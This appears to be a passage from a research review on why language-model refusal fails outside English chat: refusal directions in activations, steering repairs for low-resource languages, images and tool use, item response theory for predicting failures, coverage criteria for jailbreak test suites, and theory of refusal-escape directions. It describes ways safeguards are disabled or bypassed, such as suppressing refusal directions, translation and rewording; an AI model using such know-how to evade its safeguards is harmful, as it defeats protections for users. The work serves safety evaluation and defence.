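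A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without causing refusal. Harmful prompts might mention weapons more often, and the direction could reflect this whether or not the model uses it. Researchers test for a causal role by changing the activations along the direction and checking whether refusals change too. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) recounts that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that strengthening such a direction induced refusal and suppressing it disabled refusal, but that later work found several directions are involved.

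A direction in a model's activations can predict unsafe behaviour even when suppressing that direction does not reduce refusal. In all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a low score predicted an unsafe tool call, but suppressing the direction lowered refusal in chat for only three of them and raised it for Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) describes a different mismatch in models that pass each input through the same layers several times. Harm was almost fully readable after one pass, but along a different direction from the one that the finished computation uses.

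### Two explanations for failures outside English

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language. The directions were roughly parallel. Adding the one from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages, so these models don't seem to learn refusal separately for each language. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%.

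If the direction is shared, something else must explain why refusal fails outside English. Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured it with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and *b* is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. English had the highest average in all three models they measured. But their own figures for Llama-3.1-8B don't fit the explanation well:

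| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

If poor separation caused the failures, they should be worse in German than in Yoruba. Silhouette scores also depend on the distance between whole vectors, so differences unrelated to harm can lower the score even if one direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well.

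Aziz and colleagues measured separation along the direction itself, using the same three models and an expanded version of the same prompts in 23 languages. These are the refusal rates for harmful prompts:

| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource | 6 low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
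| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

They computed one direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all the others. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the rest, including some where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, so fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. Most of these languages therefore resemble language A in the example.

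The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that the harmful prompts the models didn't refuse lay between the harmful and harmless groups, where a downward shift would put them. AUC is also the better test of whether the model has usable information about harm, so the evidence favours Aziz and colleagues' explanation for these models.

The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, though, not innocent questions about dangerous subjects, so a direction could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by subject alone. Pairs of prompts such as how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon would be a harder test.

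### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to build a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier uses each prompt's position along ten directions from the high-resource languages to label the prompt harmful or harmless. The method then raises the harmfulness score of prompts labeled harmful, so that the model is more likely to refuse them, and lowers the score of prompts labeled harmless to avoid over-refusal. For each low-resource language, 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples help set the classifier's threshold.

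The table gives selectivity in the six low-resource languages, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones:

| Model | Unmodified | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with 32 examples of each kind added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

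With the same data, two earlier methods that also adjust activations averaged 33.6 (CAST) and 6.8 (AdaSteer). CAST was therefore no better than leaving the models unmodified, and AdaSteer refused 52.8% of harmless prompts.

Llama did worse without examples from the test language, and examples from other low-resource languages helped it less. Aziz and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. For Gemma, F1 averaged 0.912 when the added examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from another low-resource language. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A few examples in one language might work for several languages in some models but not in others.

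Many failures remained after the repair, for different reasons in different models. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled the prompt harmless. In 68% of Qwen's, it had correctly labelled the prompt harmful, but the model still didn't refuse after the method raised the score. A better threshold can't fix these cases, which occurred with 52% of all harmful prompts in Amharic.

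Some of the replies not counted as refusals may not be harmful answers. Before the repair, the three models scored between 23% and 35% in four of the low-resource languages on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%. Models this weak in a language will often give muddled replies, which don't count as refusals. The near-chance scores also mean that the models had little ability for the repair to damage, so the stable results afterward are weak evidence that it is harmless.

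### How many examples each problem needs

A threshold is one number, so a few examples can locate it. A new direction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose that each of a vector's *d* coordinates varies independently with standard deviation *σ*. With *b* examples, the typical error in the average score is *σ*/√*b*, while the error in the whole average vector is about

*σ*√(*d*/*b*).

For Llama-3.1-8B, *d* is 4,096, so the second error is 64 times as large as the first, and reducing it to match would take 4,096 times as many examples. The true ratio is smaller because real coordinates are correlated, but Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern. One or two examples of each kind often improved the threshold noticeably, while a direction computed from the same few low-resource examples usually did worse than the high-resource direction.

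A missing representation is a bigger problem than a poorly estimated one. If the model's activations don't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the model has to learn the distinction, which may require more training in the language as well as more refusal examples. Developers can check for this before choosing a repair by measuring AUC on labelled prompts. However, Aziz and colleagues adjusted activations while the models ran, and didn't test whether adding the same 64 examples to refusal training would have the same effect.

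Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, did use training. They looked for neurons (single units in the network) that contribute to refusing harmful requests but not to ordinary replies, and linked those that worked together in neighbouring layers into "safety pathways". English shared a small part of its pathways with each of nine other languages. Disabling the shared part in Qwen3-8B raised average compliance with harmful requests outside English from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling an equal number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. Oddly, disabling all of a language's pathways, including the shared ones, raised it only to 82.7%.

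Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters in the English pathways, less than 1% of the model, on safe replies in English and in translation. These are the average compliance rates on the multilingual requests from Deng and colleagues:

| Model | Before | Random pathways trained | Safety pathways trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
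| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The choice of pathways made most of the difference for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama improved almost as much with random ones.

A further test with Gemma left one of five languages out of training at a time. Average compliance in the held-out language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, which fits the strong transfer to held-out languages in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment. But the gains were uneven. Compliance fell by 79% in Nepali but only 44% in Bengali, although the languages are related and each was in the training data when the other was held out.

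### Refusals as fixed replies

Even when a model uses the same internal mechanism to recognize harm across different inputs, that recognition may only weakly affect its reply. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". They then trained the underlying model to answer harmful prompts with a stock refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or an explanation specific to each request.

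The model learned the stock refusal as easily as the unrelated sentence. Within about 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost exactly on both the training prompts and new harmful ones. Refusal training with a stock reply can therefore teach a model when to produce a string without connecting that string to what the person asked.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether refusal survives later fine-tuning. They gave models safety training with either blunt refusals or explanations, followed by ordinary training. The figures are the share of harmful replies to harmful requests:

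| Model and safety replies | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, blunt refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, blunt refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Both models were safer after further training if they had been given explanations, but much of that advantage was already there beforehand. The requests kept their usual form, so these tests measure retention rather than transfer. Replies that depend on the meaning of a request might also transfer better to new languages or encodings, but testing this would require training on replies that do and don't depend on meaning, then comparing the results on a language or encoding left out of training.

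### Images

For images, some evidence points to a shifted score and some to a missing representation. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) applied a refusal direction computed from text to models that also accept images. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmful images more often than safe ones, but they also refused too many safe ones because both kinds of image scored high on the text direction. This is the opposite of the shift in low-resource languages.

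D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shift from randomly coloured images with no meaningful content, and subtracted their average vector from every image's vector. This moved safe images towards the activations of harmless text, and unsafe ones towards those of harmful text. Subtracting the same vector from every image's vector lowers every score by the same amount, so it works much like changing the threshold and can't change which image scores higher. Their full method also adjusts how strongly it steers each input, and it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal of video jailbreaks by 59.4 points without any multimodal safety data.

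The correction probably has to be specific to each model. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching an irrelevant image made three models more cautious and two much less cautious, and had no effect on three others. With a blank image, Pixtral-12B's compliance rose from 48% to 81%.

Li and colleagues studied ten models that refused harmful images less often than harmful text. In each model, they identified 48 to 130 neurons that support refusal of harmful text, but no more than nine that support refusal of harmful images. Disabling the text neurons also lowered refusal of harmful images, by an average of 20 points, while disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect.

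They also conclude that five directions capture refusal for text while images need at least 50, but this is less convincing. In Qwen2.5-VL, suppressing five text directions lowered refusal by only five points, so those directions can't account for most refusal. For images, after subtracting the effect of random directions, suppressing five directions lowered refusal by 22 points and suppressing 50 lowered it by 28, so five were enough to produce most of the measured effect.

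Requests for coordinates in an image come closer to language B. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* places them on a scale where harmless text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1. In VisionReasoner-7B, harmful coordinate requests averaged 0.08 before safety training and harmless ones averaged 0.04. After training, the averages were 0.49 and 0.11. Moving a threshold would have done little before training because the two averages were so close. The training created most of the separation, at least on this scale.

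### Conversations, long inputs and tools

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the representation of harm changes during a conversation and often differs from the representation in single messages. Harm became easier to separate as the conversation continued, while successful attacks were associated with changes in partly distinct representations of refusal. The models apparently got better at recognizing harm without becoming more likely to refuse. There seems to be no comparable study of input length. Fu and colleagues padded requests with up to 64,000 tokens of book text, but measured the replies, not the activations.

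The evidence is better for tool use. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations in chat and used it to score the same requests with tools. AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across eight models, so the activations still carried information about harm. But at similar scores, the models refused much less often with tools than in chat, especially when the score was fairly low. The threshold for refusing seemed to be higher with tools, whereas in low-resource languages the score itself falls.

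Gupta and colleagues found that the score itself also fell with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat value eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls in four models, but 90% in Gemma. A higher threshold would explain why restoring the score often wasn't enough.

Most of the improvement came from models making no calls. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Pushing the score higher prevented more unsafe calls, but in three models the strongest push that still left the output readable also prevented 82% to 90% of harmless calls. The direction mainly affects whether these models act, so a few examples that reset a threshold probably won't teach them which actions are safe.

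## Statistical models that predict failures on untested inputs

A developer who has tested a model in nine languages may want to estimate how it will behave in a tenth. If the results so far follow a regular pattern, a statistical model may be able to extend that pattern to untested inputs, without a theory of refusal or access to the model's activations.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from human testing, where it helps to compare people who have taken different exams. Suppose Ana gets 8 out of 10 on an easy exam and Ben gets 6 out of 10 on a hard one. We can't tell from these scores alone who knows more. But if the exams share a few questions, called anchors, testers can use the answers to those questions to put Ana and Ben on the same scale. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used anchors to compare students who took AI-written exams with students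 whose questions came from standardized tests.

In the simplest version, each person has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *β*, and the probability of a correct answer is

σ(*θ* − *β*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. The two-parameter version multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination *α*, which controls how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. These are the probabilities of a correct answer:

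| Ability minus difficulty | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |

Nobody can measure these quantities directly, so software estimates them from a grid of people and questions, where each filled cell records a right or wrong answer. It searches for the values that would make those answers most likely, and can then estimate the probability of a correct answer in any empty cell.

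To study refusal, researchers treat language models as the people, harmful requests as the questions, and safe replies as the correct answers. A difficult request is then one that even careful models tend to answer.

### Predicting how a new model will do

Item response theory can reduce the number of requests needed to test models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks, choosing each model's next request based on its earlier replies. A small selection of requests was usually enough to rank the models almost as the full benchmark did. On every benchmark where the two rankings could reach a correlation of 0.90, the method reached it with at least 80% fewer requests.

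In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted a model's compliance rate from models that reply in similar ways. After five test prompts, predictions from item response theory alone were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Adding the similarity measure and the model's observed compliance on those prompts cut the average error to 10.8 points. Replies to harmless prompts predicted compliance about as well as replies to prompts about a typical category of harm.

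Both studies predict how a new model will handle familiar prompts, whereas the coverage question is about how a familiar model will handle a new form of prompt.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is slightly more relevant, because one of its eight benchmarks tests whether models refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles. The paper estimates a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then uses factor analysis to find a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among these estimates. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The benchmark of unusual styles shared a factor with two more conventional refusal benchmarks, so models that are strict about ordinary requests also tend to be strict about restyled ones.

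This correlation doesn't show that refusal transfers. If restyling lowered every model's refusal rate by 40 points, the models would keep the same order and the correlation would be perfect. The factors may also partly reflect scoring methods. The third factor groups AdvBench with a health benchmark, and these are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching replies for fixed phrases.

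Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which statisticians designed the standard methods. A large exam may have thousands of test-takers, while a safety benchmark may have thousands of prompts and only a hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the theory separately to two halves of their models and found that the estimates were unstable. The 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%.

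### A model with terms for language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues added language to the theory. In their model, the probability of a safe reply is

σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]).

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | Discrimination | Prompt |
| *θ* | Safety of the model | Model |
| *δ* | Adjustment to the model's safety in this language | Model and language |
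| *β* | Hardness of the prompt | Prompt |
| *γ* | General difficulty of the language | Language |
| *τ* | The prompt's own gap in this language | Prompt and language |

Suppose a model's safety is 1, the prompt's discrimination is 1, and everything else is zero. The probability of a safe reply is σ(1), or 0.73. In a language with a difficulty of 0.3, it falls to σ(0.7), or 0.67. If the prompt also has a gap of 0.9 in that language, it falls to σ(−0.2), or 0.45. For a prompt with a discrimination of 3, the same two changes lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.35.

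Zhang and colleagues set *δ*, *γ* and *τ* to zero for English, so *θ* is the model's safety in English, although they describe it as safety independent of language.

The data can't fully separate a language's difficulty, *γ*, from the gaps of individual prompts, *τ*, because adding 0.3 to *γ* and subtracting 0.3 from every *τ* in that language would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and kept their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps are small.

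They tested this choice on simulated data in which half the prompts had real gaps. When positive and negative gaps were equally common, only 4% of the chosen anchors had a gap. When every gap made the prompt harder, 60% did, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation based on their own results, 27% did. The estimated gaps of individual prompts are therefore less reliable than the model's overall predictions.

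### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues used Deng and colleagues' requests in all ten languages. They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses. Because all the configurations received the same requests, the comparison does not depend on choosing a denominator, the choice that made rankings unstable in Migone's study of 79 languages.

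In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest compliance rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of one model aren't independent, so the count by model, 6 of 16, is a better guide. If language made no difference, English would have the highest rate in about one model in ten.

The reversal was largest in Grok models with reasoning turned off, which complied with 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Failure to understand the language doesn't explain this gap, because Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of the Grok replies they checked, and excluding those replies changed each language's compliance rate by less than one percentage point.

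The cause is unknown. People wrote the requests in English, so the wording may be most effective in that language, but that wouldn't explain why only some model families show the pattern. On a second dataset, XSafety, English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had dropped out. The reversal therefore seems to depend on the requests as well as the model. A developer can't assume that refusal works best in English and that all the remaining risk lies in other languages.

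### Gaps for individual prompts

Some requests were much harder to handle safely in a particular language than that language's general difficulty would predict. Such requests made up 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms, such as theft and weapons.

Bad translation explains little of this. Its correlation with the gaps was about 0.10, so it accounts for about 1% of their variation. But a weak overall correlation can hide a few serious cases. Native speakers rated 945 of the translations and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. One of the largest gaps in the study came from a Bengali translation that turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up, so that gap isn't evidence that refusal failed to transfer.

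Culture may explain some of the rest. In 12 of 30 accurately translated prompts with extreme gaps, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. An obvious use of these estimates would be to fine-tune on the prompts with the largest gaps, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work.

### Predicting results in a missing language

To test the model's predictions, Zhang and colleagues hid part of the data, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here shows how well the predictions separate safe replies from unsafe ones. They hid a random fifth of the results, then a whole language, then all the models from one company:

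| Basis of the prediction | Random fifth hidden | Language hidden | Company hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| The prompt's average in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Item response theory without prompt gaps | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full item response theory | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The full model did best on random gaps in the data, with an AUC of 0.940 when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the predictions. When they hid a whole language, the AUC was still 0.875, so failures in an unseen language can be predicted much better than chance.

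The comparison with simple averages is less impressive than it looks, because there is no data to compute a prompt's average in the hidden language. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a fairer baseline, the prompt's average in the other nine languages. The prompt gaps don't help here, since the statistical model can't estimate them for a language with no data. Its accuracy must come from its estimates of which models are generally safer and which prompts are generally harder.

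AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance of a safe reply to one prompt and 85% to another, and the true figures in the new language are 60% and 40%. The order is correct, but a developer who relied on these predictions would badly underestimate the risk. To predict the overall refusal rate, the model needs the language's difficulty *γ*, which can't be estimated from other languages without a further assumption. Because *γ* is a single number, a small test in the new language might be enough to estimate it, much as a few examples were enough for Aziz and colleagues to adjust a threshold.

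### From languages to other surface features

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. A model that refuses requests about weapons, for example, usually refuses requests about fraud as well. In their factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second. On XSafety the ratio was 3.31, just above the minimum of 3 they required for using a single safety score.

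This dominant factor spans types of harm, not surface features, so it gives no reason to expect that a model that refuses well in short chats will also refuse in long documents, in images or when using tools. Even across types of harm, it doesn't prove that models have one mechanism for refusal, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The factor may instead arise because some developers train more thoroughly on every type.

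Researchers could put other features into the same equation by giving each length, encoding or modality its own difficulty. Here is an invented example for a model with a safety of 3, where Swahili and a long document each add 1.5 to the difficulty:

| Input | Calculation | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Short, English | σ(3) | 95% |
| Short, Swahili | σ(3 − 1.5) | 82% |
| Long, English | σ(3 − 1.5) | 82% |
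| Long, Swahili | σ(3 − 1.5 − 1.5) | 50% |

Each change alone lowers the rate by less than 14 points, but both together lower it by 45, even though the equation has no separate term for the combination. Two small drops in separate tests can therefore predict a large one when the features change together. If the true rate for long inputs in Swahili were only 20%, the equation would need an extra term, and the developer could learn its size only by testing that combination. None of these studies has fitted this kind of model to length, encoding or modality.

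### Measuring what a test suite covers

Item response theory needs replies from many models, whereas coverage criteria use the internal activity of one model to judge whether a set of test prompts is varied enough. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because code that no test runs may contain undetected bugs. For neural networks, older coverage criteria measure quantities such as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) tried such criteria on language models, using ordinary queries and jailbreaks.

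Most neurons have little to do with safety, so a harmless question on a new subject can raise neuron coverage a lot. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose to measure coverage only within the part of a model's activations that varies among harmful requests. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the model's middle-layer activations for a calibration set of 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm.
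2. Find the 64 directions in which these activations vary most.
3. Measure how far the activations for each test prompt extend in each direction.
4. Calculate six coverage scores for the whole test suite.

The simplest score is the share of directions in which at least one prompt passes a threshold, so a suite that reaches 48 of the 64 directions scores 75%. Another score counts pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together. A prompt that activates 24 directions covers 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or 14%. Combinatorial test design also counts pairs, but of feature values, such as Swahili with a long input. The other four scores measure which directions dominate a prompt, how strongly prompts activate each direction, and how many clusters of similar requests the suite reaches, both near their centres and far from them.

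Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful requests and added different kinds of prompts. A good measure should rise most for successful jailbreaks and hardly at all for paraphrases or harmless prompts. These are the average changes in coverage for three models of about 7 billion parameters, using requests from two benchmarks:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
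|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC scores rose little for harmless prompts, while scores on the neuron criteria rose more for them than for any other kind of prompt. When a suite of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, its RACC score rose by 52% and its neuron score by 1%.

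The advantage of jailbreaks over ordinary harmful requests is less secure. Wei and colleagues report that jailbreaks consistently added more coverage than ordinary requests when they varied the settings of the three scores for single directions, but their figures for the Vicuna model nearly always show the opposite. Individual prompts can also score oddly. A harmless question about protecting user data from hackers added the most pairs of directions.

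The bigger problem for surface features is that RACC is designed to treat paraphrases as redundant. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense requests were close to paraphrases, yet they got past many refusals. If a translated or reworded request activates the same directions as the original, RACC will count it as already covered, even if the model refuses one and answers the other. This could easily happen, because the studies of low-resource languages and tool use found that activations often carry information about harm even when refusal fails. RACC mainly measures coverage of harmful subjects. In Vicuna, the leading directions corresponded to themes such as deception, harassment and weapons.

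### The calibration set

RACC's scores depend on the requests in the calibration set. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm at a time, then scored test suites that each covered two categories. The average score was 10% lower when only one category matched than when both did, and 25% lower when neither matched. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that RACC can undervalue tests of a harm that the developer forgot to include, where new tests might be most useful.

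A very small calibration set doesn't work well either. Ten requests can define at most nine directions, and with only ten, jailbreaks raised Vicuna's coverage less than ordinary harmful requests did (0.7% compared with 1.7%). With 20 requests the order was correct, with jailbreaks higher, and with 100 the difference was clear (10.2% compared with 5.8%). To measure coverage of languages or encodings, developers would probably have to include examples of them in the calibration set, so they would need to know in advance which features matter.

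### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

In the first of two practical uses they tested, Wei and colleagues had RACC rank batches of prompts by how much coverage each batch would add. Half the prompts in the pool were useful harmful requests, and the rest were paraphrases or harmless prompts. The first half of RACC's ranking contained between 66% and 75% of the useful prompts, depending on the version and benchmark, compared with 25% to 38% for the neuron criteria. A random order would find about 50%, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance, which accounts for much of RACC's lead over them.

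In the second test, 70% of the prompts in the pool were failed jailbreak attempts and 30% were successful ones. Halfway through, RACC had selected an average of 110 to 115 successful attempts, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria. It also reached more categories of harm (37 or 38, compared with 33). Wei and colleagues give no result for a random order.

This is some evidence that coverage helps find failures sooner, but only among prompts whose results the researchers already knew. It doesn't show that a suite with higher coverage would reveal new kinds of failure. The models were also small and fairly old, and RACC needs access to activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

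There is even less evidence about training, because Wei and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models on the prompts that RACC selected. To find out whether coverage improves refusal, they could build two sets of refusal examples of the same size, one with much higher coverage, and train a copy of the same model on each. Testing both copies in a language or encoding absent from both sets would show whether the extra coverage helps refusal transfer.

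## What mathematical theory can say about coverage

Statistical models predict behavior on untested inputs from patterns in test results. A theorem could go further and give conditions under which refusal must carry over to a new form of input, but it is hard to know whether a language model meets those conditions.

### Training on transformed copies

Write an input as (*c*, *s*), where *c* is the content of the request and *s* lists its surface features, such as Swahili, 100,000 tokens and one turn. Let *f*(*c*, *s*) be the probability that the model refuses. If refusal depends on content alone, then

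*f*(*c*, *s*) = *f*(*c*, *s*′)

for every content *c* and every two forms *s* and *s*′. Mathematicians call such a function invariant to *s*. It must also be high for harmful content and low for harmless content.

Developers usually teach invariance through data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples and keeping the correct response the same. Suppose *T* translates a request *x* into Swahili. Training on both versions pushes *f*(*T*(*x*)) towards *f*(*x*), and if training succeeds on every copy, the two are equal for those requests. The model should then respond similarly to new Swahili requests and their untranslated versions if the new requests resemble the training requests, as happened with new past-tense requests after the past-tense repair.

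Nothing similar follows for a transformation that the training left out. Consider two rules:

- Refuse all harmful requests.
- Refuse harmful requests in English or Swahili, and answer everything else.

The rules give identical responses on English and Swahili data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. In Yoruba, they give different responses to every harmful request. Which rule a model learns depends on its pretraining, architecture and training algorithm, so any guarantee for Yoruba needs an assumption about at least one of these.

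Because of mismatched generalization, a model may understand a new form of input without behaving safely on it. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that when an input's form changed but its meaning didn't, competence carried over, while safe behaviour did so much less reliably.

Combinations raise a further problem. Let *U* add padding to a request. Training on plain, translated and padded requests can secure *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(*U*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for plain requests. It doesn't constrain *f*(*T*(*U*(*x*))), the refusal rate for requests that are both padded and translated, because *U*(*x*) is no longer a plain request. If translation made no difference to any input, padded ones included, then

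*f*(*T*(*U*(*x*))) = *f*(*U*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*),

and the combination would need no examples of its own. But a developer who trains on one change at a time has no guarantee of this stronger condition.

### Whether a network can be exactly invariant

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) applies the same ideal to the inside of a network. It treats an input as the vectors the model processes rather than as words, so the input can change by tiny amounts in any direction. Only some of these changes affect the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. Ideally, a change that doesn't affect this estimate wouldn't affect refusal either. The paper calls directions that change refusal without changing the estimate refusal-escape directions.

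Suppose, as an invented example, that each input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The model's reading of harm depends only on *x*₁, while its refusal score is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. The refusal score rises fastest in the direction (3, 4). Removing the part that also affects the reading of harm leaves (0, 4), which is an escape direction. Lowering *x*₂ by 1 lowers the refusal score by 4 without changing the model's reading of harm.

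Chen and colleagues prove that each escape direction is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Three of these parts are hard to adjust directly:

- normalization, which rescales the activations
- the connections that carry activations past each layer unchanged
- a mismatch at the end, between what determines refusal and what the model registers as harm

Under these assumptions, the source of each contribution is either zero throughout a region of harmful inputs or nonzero almost everywhere in it. The rest of the network would have to cancel the nonzero contributions exactly while still giving good answers to harmless requests, so there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

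This makes perfect invariance unlikely, but the theorem doesn't measure how large the escape directions are. A coefficient of 0.001 in place of the 4 would also produce an escape direction, though it might never change a reply. An escape direction also may not correspond to any real change in wording. In the experiments, successful jailbreaks moved the model from refusing to answering mostly through the mismatch at the end. This fits the results on tool use, where activations still carried information about harm but the models refused less often.

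### Distance between the old inputs and the new

If exact invariance is out of reach, a developer might settle for a limit on how much worse the model does in a new form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known limit. They consider a source domain, which supplies the training data, and a target domain, where the classifier will work. A refusal rule *h* can be wrong by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, and its error rates in the two domains satisfy

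*ε*_T(*h*) ≤ *ε*_S(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

Here *ε*_S is the error in the source domain and *ε*_T the error in the target domain. The divergence *d*, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how much the rate at which two candidate rules disagree can differ between the domains. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error that any single candidate rule achieves across both domains.

The invented languages from the discussion of the harmfulness direction show how the terms work. In English, harmful prompts averaged 6.4 and harmless ones 1.4. The averages were 3.2 and 0.4 in language A, and 1.8 for both kinds in language B. Suppose that half the prompts are harmful, that every prompt scores the average for its kind and language, and that the only candidate rules are thresholds on the score. The model refuses any prompt that scores above 4.

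| Target | Error in English | ½*d* | *λ* | Limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For thresholds, ½*d* is the largest difference between the two domains in the share of prompts that score within any one interval. Half of language A's prompts score between 3 and 3.5, and no English prompts do, so ½*d* is 0.5. A threshold of 2 would work in both languages, so *λ* is zero and the whole limit comes from the shift in scores. In language B no threshold works, and the limit of 1.5 is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

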